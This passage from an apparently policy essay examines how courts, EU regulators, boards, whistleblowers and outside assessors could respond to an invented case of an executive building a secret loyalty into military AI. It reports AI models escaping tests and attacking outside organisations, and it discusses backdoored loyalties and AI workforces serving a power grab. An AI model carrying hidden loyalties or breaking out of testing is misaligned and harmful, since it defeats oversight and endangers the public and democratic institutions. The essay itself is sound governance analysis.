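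Foreign customers could prepare for this by asking the developer, when they buy a model, to leave copies of the training records with a trusted third party in their own country. Developers would object that the copies would attract spies, and the US government might use export controls to forbid the arrangement.

### What the European Union could do

European regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

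The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the Commission couldn't inspect the version on the American military's network. But the Act still applies to a commercial model in Europe, even if an army uses a closely related one. If both came from the same training run, the Commission might find the secret loyalty in the commercial version.

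European governments could narrow the exclusion, but that would subject their own armies to the Act without giving the EU any power over the American military. It would be more useful to make developers tell the Commission which commercial models share training with a military system. The Pentagon might reasonably worry that such a list would help an enemy look for weaknesses.

The Commission is already preparing cases against two American developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, it is still assessing the companies'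 answers.

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. In the invented case, the developer could similarly argue that the Act doesn't cover the next military model, but it couldn't argue this about a commercial model that Europeans were already using.

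Political pressure may threaten a European case more than any exclusion. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a complicit president could threaten tariffs or forbid the developer to send technical information abroad. The Commission could still fine the company or restrict its sales. But Washington could do Europe a lot of damage in response, whereas Britain had little means of retaliating when American prosecutors penalised BAE.

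### What happens when a board acts

The company's board could dismiss the chief executive before a committee had drafted a subpoena.

On November 17 Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring Jensen Huang back. It reinstated him on November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Trump told CNBC that the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. His administration had also assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national-security concerns. The directors also had a commercial motive, since Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after the resignation and its shares rose 31% on the day he returned.

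Boards can also back down without pressure from a president. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In the invented case, employees might likewise support a popular chief executive and call the logs forged.

A developer's charter could bar the board from reinstating a chief executive suspected of a power grab until outside investigators report. Investors would probably object, because a board that dismissed an innocent person couldn't quickly correct its mistake. Even without such a rule, the company should cut off a dismissed executive's access to its models and computers within the hour. Huang was away from Nvidia for 11 days, and a chief executive who still had access to a loyal AI workforce might do a lot in that time.

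### Protecting the people who know

A board can act only on what somebody tells it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law or failures to deal with a specific danger. The last category matters because building a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal.

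Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take office on January 3, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the current proposals don't go far enough. They recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press reports. An engineer on a classified project couldn't count on the press in the same way.

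The bill deals with retaliation at work and wouldn't give anyone new access to classified files. Congress could separately let engineers take secrets directly to members of the intelligence and armed services committees, without asking the agency involved, and let them sue if their employer punished them for it. Employees of intelligence contractors can't currently bring such suits.

Committee members could act on the information even if the president were complicit. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court confirmed the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. Members' ability to make secrets public is also why presidents resist direct disclosure to Congress. Presidents have long claimed the final say over who may see national-security secrets, and a careless or partisan member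 could do real harm by revealing them.

These protections help only if a person has seen something, and few employees may have seen an order that research agents carried out.

### Outside assessors and their redacted reports

Outsiders with good access might notice what busy employees miss. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

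OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Some redactions are necessary because thieves could otherwise use a report to steal a model's weights. But a developer could also remove a paragraph that would alarm the public. The agreements could let assessors say that a redaction had changed their conclusions and show the full text to the whole board. For classified work, assessors would need security clearances, which the executive branch controls. A complicit president could use that control to keep them away from the military model, but would find it harder to stop them from examining the company's own training systems.

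Both arrangements are voluntary, so a chief executive under suspicion could try to end them, though that would increase suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But this would give foreign spies another target, and whoever approved the reviewers could favour lenient ones.

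### Rules to adopt before a scandal

Davidson and colleagues recommend several rules that would make a power grab harder to attempt. Developers should train their research models to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and their security should work even against senior executives. In the invented case, a refusal would have forced the chief executive to ask human engineers for help, and one of them might have told the board. But an executive who can get a version of the model without this training doesn't have to ask anyone, so the training would achieve little without the security.

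They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, never let one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and keep government AI from serving partisan interests. Congress could require the army to run its most important tasks on a second model every year and report how long the switch took. Commanders would complain about practising with a model that might be worse. But if the army asked for more time, a judge deciding whether to order a suspect model off the network could compare that request with how long the latest switch took.

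Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature. Senate staff can use basic versions of three chatbots but not the AI agents that many companies use, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). A Senate investigator with a million pages of logs would therefore have much weaker tools than the developer. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, told NPR that tools that might send data elsewhere are a significant risk for Congress. A separate network for investigations would reduce that risk. Sharing models that can design weapons or break into computers would be more dangerous, so for those models it might be enough to let outsiders watch how the developer uses them.

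Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. A president can rewrite an executive order alone and can push the Pentagon to change its purchasing rules, but repealing a statute takes Congress. The president has even less control over state laws, company charters and assessors' contracts, so they should hold up better if the president is complicit. But opening the military's own records would take a federal law.

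Such a law would be easiest to pass while nobody is under suspicion. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have good reason to support protections if they don't know who will be able to abuse AI later. From January, one party will hold the White House and the other Congress, and neither can be sure who will control the military's models after the 2028 election.
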